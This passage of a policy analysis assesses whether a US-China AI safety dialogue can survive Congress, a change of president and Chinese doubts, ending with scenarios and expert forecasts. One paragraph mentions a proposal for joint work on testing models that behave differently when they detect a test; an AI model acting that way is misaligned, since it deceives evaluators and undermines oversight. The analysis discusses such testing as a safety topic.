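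The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. The Republican Lankford was more open to talks than the Democrat Blumenthal in their comments to Semafor. Members of both parties firmly oppose giving China better chips. After Trump allowed sales of the H200, they introduced more than 20 bills to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, according to The Star's *Trump’s China thaw faces resistance from Congress and his own administration* (2026). Congress is therefore more likely to disrupt the trade truce, on which the dialogue now depends, than to attack the dialogue directly.

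### What the new Congress can do

The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will give supporters of AI talks more influence from January. Khanna's recent hearings were "shadow" hearings, which a minority party organises without official powers. The majority in each chamber chooses its committee chairs, who can call official hearings and demand documents. Democrats could use these powers to ask the Treasury who staffs the dialogue and whether the incident channel works, neither of which the administration has explained.

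Congress cannot make Trump negotiate. A treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so Khanna's proposal would require many Republican votes. Congress could more easily pay for a permanent office to run the dialogue and require yearly reports on it. Trump might veto such a law, but it would be harder for him to reject as part of a large defence or spending bill. The office would also still exist when a new president arrived, which would help the talks continue.

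Congress has tried to stop talks of this kind too. In 2011, it barred the White House science office, which Kratsios now heads, from spending money on bilateral activities with China. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the science office had broken the law by taking part in talks with Chinese officials that May. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not constitutionally restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. A hostile Congress could probably make the AI talks awkward and legally risky without being able to end them.

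The administration has not tried very hard to win Congress over. Before the Beijing summit, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP complained in *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026) that the administration had not consulted Congress about a possible deal. Leaving Congress out made the talks quicker to arrange, but it means few members have any stake in preserving them.

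### Possible successors

Vance and Rubio are the most obvious Republican candidates to succeed Trump, and neither is known to have said whether he would keep the dialogue. Vance has been the more sceptical. He warned about authoritarian regimes in a speech in Paris, and in May 2025 he told the New York Times that he doubted the United States could pause AI development if China did not. But he joined Bessent in questioning AI companies about Mythos, so he may see the danger differently now. In November, Rubio reported technical conversations with China, and he wanted the presidents to discuss AI.

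Khanna often appears on lists of possible Democratic candidates, and he is the only one of the three with a detailed plan for an agreement with China. A Democratic president who shared his views would probably want a more ambitious negotiation than Bessent's. Even so, the change of president could interrupt the existing talks, since new presidents tend to replace their predecessors' arrangements with their own.

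### How Chinese officials and scholars see American continuity

Chinese experts have good reason to doubt that any American promise will last. Trump imposed tariffs in his first term, Biden widened export controls, and Trump imposed much higher tariffs in 2025. Brookings' *What awaits the next Trump-Xi meeting* describes a successful summit as highly desirable for Beijing, but finds that Chinese attitudes towards a "deal" with Washington have shifted after these measures.

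Trump's personal control over policy adds to the uncertainty. So few people now decide American economic policy that Chinese officials cannot rule out new tariffs within a year or two, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *At APEC, Trump and Xi Seek a US-China Trade Truce*. That control also lets Trump make concessions that a more orthodox president would not. China therefore has a reason to settle what it can while he is in office, and to avoid promises that would still bind it under a less friendly successor.

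Some Chinese scholars trust leverage more than goodwill. Pekingnology's *Post APEC, Chinese scholars weigh limited easing in China–U.S. rivalry* reports that participants at a Tsinghua University forum three days after the Busan meeting credited tariff truces and China's control of rare earths with moderating the rivalry. China has no equivalent leverage to keep an AI safety dialogue going. The chip rule that came less than two weeks after the midterms is consistent with columnist Chen Xia's prediction of a return to containment, although a scandal at Nvidia had much to do with the rule's timing.

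Chinese officials express more confidence in public than the scholars do. They say the AI talks came from agreements between the two presidents and are part of a stable relationship. The presidents' backing helps while Xi and Trump are both in power, since a Chinese ministry will not readily abandon something Xi has endorsed. But Xi had also endorsed the Geneva dialogue, which still did not continue in 2025.

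### Routine, tied to summits, or lapsed

| Outcome | Conditions | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue becomes routine | Both governments fix how often to meet and name offices that keep the job when ministers change | A session away from any summit, with technical agencies present; tests of the incident channel; a meeting during a tariff dispute |
| It stays tied to summits | The presidents keep meeting and extending the truce, but set no schedule for AI | Sentences on AI in summit readouts, with little activity in between |
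| It lapses | The truce collapses, a crisis over Taiwan stops contacts, or new officials do not take up the talks | Missed dates that nobody explains; spokespeople who mention "communication" but no meeting |

At the Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped the November meeting would turn the talks into a "structured ongoing dialogue" and give the two sides a way to discuss cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible. China Daily reported that Sheehan also suggested technical exchanges, for example on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Neither the ongoing dialogue nor a way to discuss incidents had appeared by early December, which suggests that even modest and sensible plans need more time or more staff than the governments have given them.

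James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the same audience that arms control was not a suitable model at this stage. The two governments see the risks differently, and they lack the data that arms control negotiators would need. He expected more from standards and guidelines. If he is right, a routine dialogue would consist of fairly dull meetings between technical officials, which presidents would have little reason to announce or cancel.

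In 2027, the dialogue will most likely stay tied to the presidents' meetings. Both leaders have publicly endorsed it, they give up almost nothing by continuing it, and they can mention it when trade talks go slowly. This arrangement is weak because it depends on summits. If no working session is publicly known by the middle of 2027, outsiders should regard the dialogue as lapsed in practice, even if both foreign ministries still refer to it.

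Several experts think the wider relationship could deteriorate sooner. Hass told the South China Morning Post in June, in an article carried by The Star, that the calm between Trump and Xi had no document or structured agreement behind it. If either man broke their "gentleman's understanding", he expected the old disputes to return quickly. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund saw a particular danger in new American tariffs meant to replace those the Supreme Court had struck down. After the Shenzhen meeting, analysts named the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and the changed politics in Washington as further tests, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

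David Meale, a former American diplomat in Beijing now at the consultancy Eurasia Group, worries more about the next president. He expects unresolved disputes to pile up and "land on Trump's successor", who would also face a deeply rooted view in Washington that China is a risk. Jessica Chen Weiss of Johns Hopkins University thinks this consensus has already broken down. Polling gives her some support, since the share of Americans with a favourable view of China doubled between 2023 and April 2026, though only to 23%.

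Weiss seems closer to the truth on AI, at least for limited talks. Senators as different as Cantwell and Banks accept such talks, so a new president of either party could continue the dialogue without losing much political support. The greater difficulty in January 2029 will be practical, because a new administration takes months to fill its senior posts, and by then many of the people who know the other side may have left both governments.

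The present dialogue will therefore probably not continue unchanged beyond Trump's term. A new president is more likely to let it lapse for a year or two and then start another under a different name, perhaps after a frightening incident. The incident channel has a better chance of surviving if both governments open and staff it before then. A new president would have to decide to close a working channel, whereas a dialogue can end because nobody arranges the next meeting.
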